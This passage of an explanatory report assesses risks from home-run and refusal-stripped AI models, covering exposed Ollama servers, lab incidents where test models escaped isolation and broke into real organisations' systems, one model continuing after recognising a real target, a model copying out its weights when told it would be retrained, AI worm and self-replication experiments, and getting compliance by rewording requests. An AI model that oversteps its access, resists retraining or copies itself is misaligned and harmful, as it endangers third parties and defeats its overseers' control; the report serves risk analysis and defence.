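An outward connection starts on the owner's machine, as when a browser requests a web page. An inward connection starts somewhere else, as when a stranger's computer sends a request to a program on the owner's machine. Outward connections let a system affect other people, while inward connections let other people use the system. A computer can be in one of four states:

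| State | Can it reach the internet? | Can strangers reach it? | What keeps it that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No | No | It has no wired or wireless connection at all |
| Offline by setting | Not while the setting holds | Not while the setting holds | A software switch, such as flight mode |
| Online behind a home router | Yes | Usually not | The router discards requests that nobody inside asked for |
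| Open to requests from the internet | Almost always | Yes | Nothing, unless the program asks for a password |

A computer that is offline by setting still has all the hardware it needs to go online, and the owner or a program can reverse the setting in a second. Some settings do less than their names suggest. Ollama, a common program for downloading and running local models, has a "local only" mode. According to Ollama's documentation, this turns off its web search and the models that run on its own servers. The mode does not disconnect the computer, so a browser or a separate agent program can still go online. The company also says that it does not see the prompts of people who run models locally, but this privacy promise does not prevent an agent from sending emails to strangers.

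Most home systems are online behind a router, and the devices in a household usually share one public internet address. When a laptop contacts a website, the router records which device made the request and passes the reply back to it. The router normally blocks incoming requests that don't match a record, which helps protect the household from outsiders. But a typical router lets almost all outgoing traffic through, so it does little to stop a household device from harming others.

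### How a local model becomes open to strangers

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Changing one setting makes it accept them from other machines too, which is useful for things like using a model on a desktop computer from a phone. But Ollama does not require a password, so anyone who can reach the program can use it.

On a rented server with its own public address, that one change may open the model to the whole internet. At home, the router usually still blocks outside requests unless the owner sets it to forward them. The owner can also use a tunnelling service, which opens an outward connection from the computer and carries other people's requests back along it. Ollama's documentation explains how to use two of these services.

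Some people open their model to other machines without meaning to. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, point out that the local-only default applies to the ordinary installation. The official version for Docker, a popular system for packaging software, accepts requests from other machines when users follow the standard instructions. Tutorials also routinely tell readers to change the setting, and someone who copies the commands may not realize that they give other machines access.

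### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

*Silent Brothers*, a survey published in January 2026 by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-mapping company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while a steady core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the 7.23 million observations. Each observation records that the scanners saw a host, not that anybody used it.

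More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use. SentinelOne takes this as a sign that the hosts can run code and control other software, and it rates tool use without a password as the most severe risk it found. The figure probably overstates the danger, because a model can't use tools without a harness, the software that carries out its tool requests. A stranger who contacts Ollama directly would normally get the model's request back as text. The scan therefore can't show how many of these models were connected to an email account or a set of files.

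Some open systems have real tools. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes a survey in which the security company Intruder found more than 90 open installations of programs for building agents, in sectors including government and finance. Outsiders could have changed what these agents did. Users had clearly thought some of the systems were internal. The systems mostly belonged to organisations, but a household could make the same mistake.

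At least 201 of the Ollama hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had standard system prompts telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher because the scanners could read only some of the prompts. The figure covers only system prompts, so it doesn't measure how many models had been stripped of their safeguards.

It is hard to tell how many of the hosts were in homes. SentinelOne found 56% on the networks of fixed-line telecom companies, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts differently, large cloud companies had 32% and telecom or residential networks had another 32%. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposure over a year all belonged to cloud or hosting companies.

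These results may be compatible. Home internet providers often change a customer's IP address, so a scan can count one home computer several times over a year, whereas a rented server tends to keep its address. People also switch off their home computers. SentinelOne found that hosts on residential and telecom networks had more models installed than other hosts but were less likely to be running one. Homes could therefore make up a large share of all addresses ever seen and a smaller share of those open at any moment.

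### How many machines are open at once

The largest later count comes from *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning by the security company Cyera about a flaw in Ollama. It reported about 300,000 exposed servers in May 2026 but did not explain how Cyera had counted them.

Xu and colleagues scanned daily for open Ollama hosts from February 2025 to February 2026, with only a few gaps. They found 152,137 addresses in total, close to the SentinelLABS figure, but only 13,254 on an average day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day. The daily number rose by 53% over the year, from 10,473 to 16,059.

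Some apparent hosts are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 hosts on one day, and about 10,600 after removing the likely decoys. Censys then sent two harmless questions to each remaining host, and only about 1,500 answered either one. Some of the others may have been too slow to reply in time, but evidently not every host that shows up in a scan has a model that a stranger can use.

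An independent researcher's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) found more than 25,000 hosts in April 2026 by searching an index of internet devices. The same search had found 1,139 the previous September, though the researcher thinks better indexing explains some of the rise. The newest count is lower, at 7,675 open Ollama servers found by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 (Cornelißen, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, 2026).

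On this evidence, roughly 8,000 to 25,000 seems a better estimate than 300,000 for the number of machines open to strangers at one time. If a third of them are in homes, that is a few thousand households worldwide, so most people who run a model at home probably do not have a machine that strangers can reach.

Ollama is one of many such programs. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public model services across 15 programs, though some owners presumably meant theirs to be public. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a VPN company found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which required a login. The number of exposed AI tools also rose by more than 60% in nine months, according to *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026).

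### Who uses the open machines

The SentinelLABS scan can't show who used the hosts, or for what. A scanner can detect that a program answers and which models it offers, but not the requests other people have sent. It usually can't identify the owner's purpose either. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* notes that a student's project and a business handling customer data can look the same from outside. Between 8% and 12% of the 254 European hosts in that paper's sample had a model loaded at any given time, but the people using them may have been their owners.

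There is other evidence that strangers look for these machines. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown parties sending the same trivial question roughly 27,000 times, apparently to find models that would answer. Didier Stevens, an incident handler for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought they wanted to use the models rather than break into them. The Hacker News reports that Pillar Security, a security company, traced a criminal service that finds open model servers, tests the quality of their answers and resells access at a discount.

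Rapid7's November scan, the best evidence of how common such visits are, found signs of outside access in the lists of installed models on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). On 3,091 of them, the list contained distinctive markers that seem to come from automated visitors. Some of these visitors may have been researchers, and a marker doesn't show that anyone used the model to cause harm. But the findings suggest that outsiders often change things on these machines instead of only looking.

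Cornelißen explains that a visitor to an open Ollama server can install new models as well as use the existing ones. A visitor could therefore install and run a model with its safeguards removed on the machine of an owner who has downloaded only ordinary models. In principle, such a machine could also answer requests from malicious software on a victim's computer, as the separate model server did in the PromptLock experiment.

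### When laboratories misjudged isolation

Two leading AI companies disclosed in July 2026 that their models had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated. The models then got into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could carry out difficult cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, both with their refusals weakened for the test. OpenAI described the setting as "highly isolated", but the test computers could still obtain software packages through an internal service. The models found a previously unreported flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and took answers to the test from its database. They also got into four accounts on four other online services.

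Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's own security team separately noticed unusual activity. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

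In the most serious incident, a model took passwords and other credentials from a company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

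Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. This didn't block the connection, and it probably made matters worse, because the models took real companies for part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Similarly, a hobbyist who writes "you are offline" in a system prompt changes the model's input but does not disconnect the machine.

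### What the laboratory cases imply for a home machine

If teams of experts can be wrong about isolation, hobbyists probably can too. The Anthropic case supports this more strongly, because a connection was open and nobody had checked, which could have happened with any model. A hobbyist might put an agent in a virtual machine and assume it is offline, although virtual machines commonly share the host computer's connection by default. The hobbyist also has no security team to review the records.

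The OpenAI case is less relevant to a home computer because those models had to find a new flaw to get out. A desktop model probably couldn't do that against well-maintained software. Both companies had also told their models to attack something, whereas an agent sorting its owner's calendar has no such task. The cases are good evidence that people misjudge isolation, but weak evidence that a desktop system could escape a machine that really is isolated.

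The difference in ability matters less once the machine is connected to the internet. Anthropic says its models got into the three organisations by basic means and did not exploit any complex flaws. A desktop model is much weaker than Opus 4.7 at long tasks, so it would fail more often, but some systems on the internet are poorly protected. Someone using a model with its safeguards removed to attack those systems would not need one as capable as the models in OpenAI's test.

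Hobbyists can also isolate a machine more easily than laboratories can. A company running many thousands of tests needs connections to bring software in and send results out, and any of them can go wrong. The owner of one laptop can turn off the wireless connection, unplug any network cable and check that no web page will load. That check only confirms that the laptop is offline at that moment, because laptops tend to rejoin familiar networks automatically when someone turns the wireless connection back on.

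### One stripped model in each state

Suppose a novelist who doesn't want to hurt anyone runs the stripped version of Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop because the original refuses to write some of her crime scenes. She has also given it a harness with access to her email and a web browser.

With an air gap, the email and browser tools don't work, so anything that reaches another person has to go through her.

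If a setting keeps the laptop offline, the same is true until that setting changes. An email the agent wrote on Monday could wait in the outbox and go out when she reconnects on Thursday to check a train time. If she has let the agent change the computer's settings, the agent could also turn the connection back on without being asked, as a routine step in fixing a failed download.

The agent can send messages, post comments and fill in forms from behind a home router while she is asleep. Strangers can't contact the laptop directly, but they can put instructions in an email or on a web page that the agent reads. Removing the model's refusals could therefore lead to harm even though she means well. If someone plants an instruction to send threats to everyone in her address book, the original model might refuse, but the modified one is more likely to comply.

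If the model accepts requests from the internet, the owner's good intentions no longer limit what people use it for. A stranger can have it write fraudulent emails all night. The added danger is limited, because the stranger could easily run a copy of such a small model. An open machine running a much larger model would be more useful to a stranger.

The stranger does gain free computing and some distance from the crime. If the harness is open as well as the model, the fraudulent emails can also go out from the novelist's account and home connection, so anyone who traced them would find her first. SentinelOne notes that online services generally trust residential addresses more because they expect a person to be using them.

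## Whether a local system can copy itself to other machines

A connected system can affect other computers by sending them messages, and it might also copy itself onto them. The fourth premise of the case for containment is that it won't copy itself, because the weights are an enormous file and need suitable hardware.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle to copying than file size. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second can send a 13.5 GB desktop model in an hour and a half, or the other machine can download the same public file from Hugging Face. But most computers, and nearly all routers and cameras, can't run a model of that size at a useful speed.

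Self-replication means that a system places a working copy of itself on another machine. Copying the weights isn't enough, because a working copy also needs software to run them, a harness, and instructions to follow. Before installing any of this, the system needs access to the other machine. It may have a password from its owner, or it may have to break in.

### Ability, tendency and release

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Someone who wants to release an AI worm needs a system that can spread, and then tells it to do so. A system that spreads without being told to would also need a tendency to copy itself.

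An agent could copy itself without being asked and without hostile intent. Suppose an owner tells an agent to watch for cheap flights even while the laptop is off, and has given it the password to a rented server. Installing a copy of itself on the server would be a sensible way to do the job. The owner might be surprised, but nobody else would be worse off. If the agent had no such server and broke into a stranger's computer instead, it would have the same goal but would harm the stranger.

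*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, which separately tests four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. They concluded that leading models were not yet a credible threat but could already do many of these parts and were improving rapidly.

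The best of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. AISI found that the models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. It also cautioned that a model able to do each part might still fail to do them all in sequence.

The evidence about whether models tend to copy themselves is more reassuring. According to Air and colleagues, AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though the ability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on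 documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

These experiments show that particular circumstances can produce the behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how an agent that sorts its owner's email would behave. Copying an open-weight model's weights would achieve little, since anyone can already download them. The danger would come from a running copy that its owner doesn't control. Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to spread when someone tells it to, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model spread unasked.

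### Palisade's chain of copies

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole process in May 2026. They put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable website on another. They told the agent, in a single written instruction, to break into the second machine and install a full copy of its model and harness there. The researchers turned off the harness's permission prompts and gave no further help. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

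Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, running on one data-centre processor, refused in 11 of 59 runs and produced a working copy of itself in 16 of the other 48 (33%). It took control of the target in 28 runs, transferred the weights in 27 of those, and got the copy running in 16. Most failures therefore came from getting into the target or starting the copy, while transferring a file of this size over a fast connection was rarely a problem.

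Newer models did much better than older ones of the same size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, produced one in 4 of 31. Hosted models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the copy there spread to one in India. Each target had a different weakness, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped the chain when it reached its fourth machine, after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

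A single chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work. Results from the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B give some idea of the success rate. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% at the third stage. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that later copies are worse at copying themselves.

The experiment left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where a real website rarely would. The agent knew which machine to attack, and that machine always had a suitable processor. Air and colleagues think finding machines on the internet that are reachable, vulnerable and able to run the model is probably the main bottleneck.

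The researchers also note that Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for a high-end gaming card, but they ran it on a processor with 80 GB of memory. A version compressed to fit a gaming card might succeed less often. The result is strong evidence that a model small enough for a desktop computer can replicate onto a prepared server, but weaker evidence that a home computer could start a similar chain of copies.

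### A worm in a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment in which a worm had to find its own targets. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. They released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time.

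The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor. The researchers don't name the model and withheld many details of the harness to keep criminals from rebuilding it. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and placed a copy of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most.

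Guan and colleagues state that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that percentage matches 23.1 of the 31.3 weaknesses it identified. Out of all 33 machines, 23.1 is 70%. Their replication figure of 61.8% is a share of all 33 machines.

Only 44% of the model's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most of the failures happened because it wrote faulty code after choosing a reasonable approach. Once it had control, it installed a working copy 88% of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had written. Multiplying the two percentages gives a success rate of about 39% for a full attempt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calculates about 37% from slightly different figures in the same paper. The worm did better than that over a week because several copies kept trying machines where earlier attempts had failed.

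The worm could also exploit flaws that were not in its model's training data. The researchers set up three machines with flaws that became public in 2026 and gave the worm published information about the flaws. The worm took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An old model with up-to-date information can therefore threaten machines whose owners are slow to install updates.

Most of the 20.4 copies did not include the model. Of the 33 machines, 28 had no graphics processor, so a copy there consisted of the harness, which sent requests to a model running elsewhere. This lets a worm spread to a cheap camera that could not run the model itself. In the main runs, even the five machines meant to have graphics processors used a shared pool that the researchers provided.

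The main runs therefore don't show the worm supplying its own computing power, and the shared pool may have made it spread faster. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could run its own model on machines with real graphics processors. It installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

The network also made it easy for the worm to spread. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus or similar protection, and every machine could contact every other. Real networks mix updated machines with neglected ones, and sometimes people watch them for intruders. Guan and colleagues have never run the worm outside their laboratory.

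Palisade's copies carried their own model to targets that were known in advance, while Guan's worm found its own targets but relied on the researchers' processors in the main runs. Together, the experiments suggest that a self-sufficient worm is feasible in a vulnerable network with enough graphics processors, although neither demonstrated one on a real network.

### Cheap devices in ordinary homes

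The scarcity of graphics processors would matter less if a worm could use the devices people already have at home. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman suggest that small models may be only months away from spreading across smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double.

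Anthropic split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 17 minutes for a 400-token email. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware, so unfamiliar equipment may be less of a barrier to a self-copying AI than to ordinary malware.

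The researchers tested replication itself on eight simulated Android devices that they had left without passwords. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices rather than a copy of itself. It spread that model to all eight devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2.

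In Palisade's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model did complete the sequence, but the task was different. The agent had one named target, a powerful server of the kind people normally use to run models, and it could hand the installation to a second agent. Small models may manage that and still fail on a group of weak devices.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its result an upper bound on real-world success, since getting into the devices was trivial. So far, only models too large for the devices can replicate reliably. Anthropic predicts that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even if this forecast is right, it gives little indication of how often the models would succeed against devices with working passwords.

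Even a very large outbreak of this kind would have little computing power. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate for a worm that took over as many devices as Kimwolf, an existing network of more than two million infected television boxes and other devices. The worm could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. It could still send spam or attack websites, but it would not have the resources of a large AI company.

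### How much refusals slowed replication

Palisade recorded how often each model refused, so we can estimate how much removing the refusals would have changed its success rate. For the estimates in the table, we assumed that the refused runs would have succeeded as often as the others.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success in all runs | Success without refusals | Possible increase |
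|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% | 2.6 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% | 1.2 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% | None |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 124 runs and refused in 77. If it had never refused and had succeeded at the same rate as in the other 47 runs, it would have succeeded about 24 times. That 2.6-fold increase is substantial, but the other models in the table would gain less, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would gain nothing because it never refused. The estimate of 24 could also be too high, because some methods of removing refusals make a model less capable.

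A person who wants to release a worm could get much of the same increase by rewording the request. Air and colleagues tried 22 wordings and found that the Qwen models often complied when a request presented the attack as a hacking contest or a safety test. A person who tried a few wordings and kept the best one would gain less from using a model with its safeguards removed.

Refusals are harder to predict once copies start making copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in none of its 114 runs at the second stage but in 327 of 421 at the third. A worm's creator can't reword a request on a stranger's computer, so a copy that refuses may spread no further. Removing the refusals would make a worm less likely to fail this way.

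Guan and colleagues did not alter their model, yet the worm it powered still spread through most of the network. They note that an attacker who controls the machine can use software to reword requests until the model complies. The safeguards of current open-weight models therefore prevented some of the danger of self-replication, but not most of it. Better models have made a bigger difference. Claude Opus went from 6% to 81% in nine months, far more than any model in the table would gain from losing its refusals.

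### When copies multiply

A system that can copy itself doesn't necessarily spread far. Each copy must, on average, produce more than one new copy before somebody removes it or it runs out of machines to try. As a formula:

new copies per copy = machines tried × share suitable × success rate

A machine is suitable if it has a weakness the worm can use and enough computing power to run the copy. The outbreak grows while each copy makes more than one new copy on average, and shrinks when the average is below one.

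Suppose a worm needs a good graphics card and searches for one among computers on ordinary home connections. Each copy tries 1,000 machines before its host's owner notices, 1 in 1,000 machines is suitable, and one in three attempts on suitable machines succeeds, which is roughly the rate for Qwen3.6-27B. Each copy then produces 1,000 × 0.001 × 1/3, or about 0.33 new copies. The outbreak will infect an average of 0.5 machines beyond the original before it dies out.

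Suppose the same worm gets into a university's research network, where graphics processors are common and updates are often late. Each copy tries only 30 machines, but 20% are suitable, so it produces 30 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 2 new copies. After five generations, there would be 63 copies, including the original. Growth would then slow as the remaining machines became harder to infect, as it did in Guan's network.

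All of these numbers except the success rate are invented, but they illustrate why laboratory results are a poor guide to the internet. Every machine in Guan's network had a usable weakness. The share of suitable machines on the internet is unknown, and it is probably tiny for a worm that needs a large graphics processor. A worm that also uses weaker machines to run only its harness has many more targets. But each of those harness-only copies depends on a model running on another machine, and each attack takes hundreds of requests to that model, so the number of graphics processors eventually limits how many copies can work at once.

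By the same formula, refusals could matter more than their effect on a single attempt suggests. If each copy finds six suitable machines, as in the university example, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would produce about 0.4 new copies per copy at its success rate of 7%, and about 1.1 at 19%, the rate without refusals. Removing the refusals would then turn an outbreak that dies out into one that grows, at least until the machines ran out. For most combinations of success rate and number of machines, removing refusals would not have this effect, because the number of new copies per copy would stay on the same side of 1.

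An outbreak can do damage even if each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average. If that average is 0.9, the worm can be expected to infect nine machines beyond the original before it disappears. Someone could also release it from many places at once. But an outbreak that would normally grow may end early by chance, for instance if the first copy fails or the owner switches off the machine it runs on.

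A worm's success rate might also rise as it spreads, even if its model's weights stay the same. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a weight file is exact, so the copies don't vary and can't evolve by natural selection. But the text that accompanies the model, such as notes and code, can change. In Anthropic's tests, a small model set up the software 45% of the time at first. When each generation left notes for the next, that rose to between 61% and 84%, according to Volný. Guan's worm also sometimes rewrote parts of its own code to get past obstacles.

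### What patching, segmentation and detection do

Patching, or installing updates that fix known flaws, lowers the share of suitable machines. It works very well against an ordinary worm, which carries a fixed set of attacks and fails once everyone has fixed the flaws they exploit. But the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in 2017, months after the relevant patch came out, because many organisations hadn't installed it.

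An AI worm can look for a different weakness when one attack fails, so fixing a single flaw protects less. Software updates also don't fix a password reused on several machines. In the university example, the share of suitable machines would have to fall below 10% to stop the growth, which might require changing passwords and settings as well as updating software.

Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can contact only the few others it needs, which leaves each copy fewer machines to try. If a copy in the university could reach 10 machines instead of 30, it would produce about 0.7 new copies instead of 2, even if the university fixed nothing else. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic segmentation would have greatly limited their worm. Home routers already separate households to some extent, but the laptop, television and cameras inside a home usually share one network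 and can contact one another freely.

Detection shortens the time a copy runs, so the copy tries fewer machines. It can also lower the success rate if somebody interrupts an installation. A worm that carries a model leaves more signs than ordinary malware because it has to move gigabytes of data and keep a processor busy. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between speed and stealth, because a worm that spreads quickly creates more network traffic.

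Experts disagree about how much this helps. Hintze thinks the secret spread of a large current model would be easy to detect. Air and colleagues are less confident, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models between machines. Both may be right, because a 119 GB upload, the size of Palisade's largest model, would look odd coming from a home but ordinary in a data centre. But nobody is watching for such uploads from homes, except perhaps the internet provider.

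How quickly a system copies itself also affects whether defenders can stop it. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. Guan's worm took about five days to reach half of its network, because the model needed so much text to plan each attack. A security team that checked its records every day could stop a worm that slow, but the median organisation would detect it too late. A worm might be slower still on cheap home devices. Volný reports that the smaller model in Anthropic's tests took between 28 and 51 hours to set up a model.

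Internet providers can help households that don't know their devices are infected. La Nouvelle Tribune mentions earlier research on Mirai, malware that infected cameras and routers in 2016. When a provider cut off infected customers until they dealt with the problem, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which probably explains why so many infections ended without help. A worm that saved its model to disk could be more persistent.

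### Why the owner's off switch stops working

Cutting the power to the owner's machine stops the program there and any copy that depends on that machine. In Anthropic's test, shutting down the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread, because the small models on the devices couldn't continue it. Copies that contain only a harness stop working if they can't reach any machine that runs a model.

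A complete copy can run without the original, so switching off the first machine can stop the system only before the first copy is running. Once Palisade's chain had reached India, switching off the first machine in Canada would have had no effect on the three copies. Each step in that chain took about 54 minutes on average, so an owner who started such a system at bedtime could wake up too late to stop it.

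The owner of an infected machine can turn it off, but may not know that anything is running on it. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of the worm can reinfect a cleaned machine unless its owner also fixes the weakness that let the worm in.

To end an outbreak, defenders have to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy at once. The owner of the first machine can help by handing over the harness and instructions, so defenders know what signs to look for. The last few copies could still survive for years on devices that nobody updates, and start spreading again if someone connects new vulnerable machines. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for the possibility that such worms never entirely go away.

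## The combined risk from many separate machines

A home system can become common without copying itself, because people share models with one another. The fifth premise of the case for containment is that one machine can do only one machine's worth of damage. This is reasonable for a single PC, but developers and governments have to consider everyone who will run a model once it is public.

### How small chances add up

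Suppose that one million people run stripped models. Each has a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of using one to cause serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, such as ruining a small company with ransomware. These numbers are invented. Any one user's neighbours could ignore a chance that small, but across all the users:

expected serious harms per year = users × chance per user = 1,000,000 × 1/200,000 = 5

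If the users act independently, the chance of a year with no such harm is less than 1%.

Real users don't all pose the same risk, so the next example, also invented, divides the million people into three groups. It counts only the harm each person adds by using a stripped model.

| Group (invented) | People | Added harm per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 990,000 | $1 | $0.99 million |
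| Petty fraudsters | 9,900 | $1,000 | $9.9 million |
| Serious criminals | 100 | $1 million | $100 million |

The total is about $111 million, and the 100 serious criminals, who are 0.01% of the users, cause 90% of it. If half of the ordinary users gave up their models, the total would fall by less than half a percent. With 10 serious criminals, the total would be about $21 million, and with 1,000 it would be about $1 billion.

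An estimate of the total risk therefore depends mostly on the number of serious criminals, who are the hardest users to count. A survey of 10,000 randomly chosen users would include, on average, one of the 100 of them, and would identify him only if he answered honestly. The number of ordinary users is much easier to estimate but barely affects the result.

The same arithmetic applies to kitchen knives. People kill with them every year, but hardly anyone wants to ban them, partly because they are useful and partly because one person with a knife can hurt only a limited number of people. The fifth premise is strongest if the worst user of a home system is similarly limited. For now, the weakness of desktop models limits what that user can do in the most demanding attacks. The fifth premise therefore depends on the first, and both become less reliable as small models improve.

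Users also don't act entirely independently of one another. A better open-weight model can improve every fraudster's tools within days, and a bank's new payment check works against all of them at once, so the harm would probably come in waves rather than at a steady five incidents a year.

### How many stripped models there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. The researchers, at the AI security company 10a Labs, searched Hugging Face for telltale terms and found 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 then classed 3,471 as original stripped models, 8,164 as repackaged copies, 725 as blended models or harmful training datasets, and the rest as false alarms.

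Each stripped model had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, which are versions compressed into a format suited to home computers. Of all the entries, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop but also among the least capable. The count is better evidence of how many people could run a stripped model than of the most harm anyone could do with one.

The researchers did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand or measure how often it was wrong. Other counts differ widely. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026, while CBS News gives a figure of over 29,000 repositories for late September. Differences in search terms and in how copies were counted probably explain more of the gap than growth over the summer does.

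People have been publishing more models with their refusals removed, though. In late 2025, a free program reduced the removal to a single command. Garcia and colleagues found that people published about 89 original stripped models per month before the program's release and about 338 per month afterwards.

The number of models can grow fourfold without use growing as much. The number of new applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025, but that rise began months before the program came out and coincided with improvements to Ollama that made the models easier to install. Most people need only one model that works, so the thousandth model probably adds much less danger than the first.

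### Why downloads are not users

In a *Financial Times* report carried by *The Irish Times* in 2026, the program's developer said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Both figures are his own claims. The first is hard to reconcile with the 10a Labs data, which imply that roughly 800 original models had been made with his program by early March. He may have also counted repackaged copies, and people kept publishing new models after that.

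Even if the 13 million figure is exact, it counts downloads, and one user can account for many. An enthusiast may download twenty models in a month and keep only one. A company's server may download the same file every time it restarts, and researchers download models in bulk to study them. Thirteen million downloads would mean 650,000 users at an average of 20 downloads each, or 130,000 at an average of 100.

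Some downloads may not come from real users. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that impersonated an OpenAI model and installed password-stealing software. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, and investigators suspect that its creators inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. The investigators found six more repositories with similar malicious code, one of which advertised an uncensored model.

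Download counts can also understate use, because one copy can serve many people. Garcia and colleagues found 110 applications with links to the messaging service Telegram, where anyone can talk to a stripped model through a bot without installing the model. One machine running such a bot could have thousands of users, which is another weakness in the fifth premise.

### What people build with stripped models

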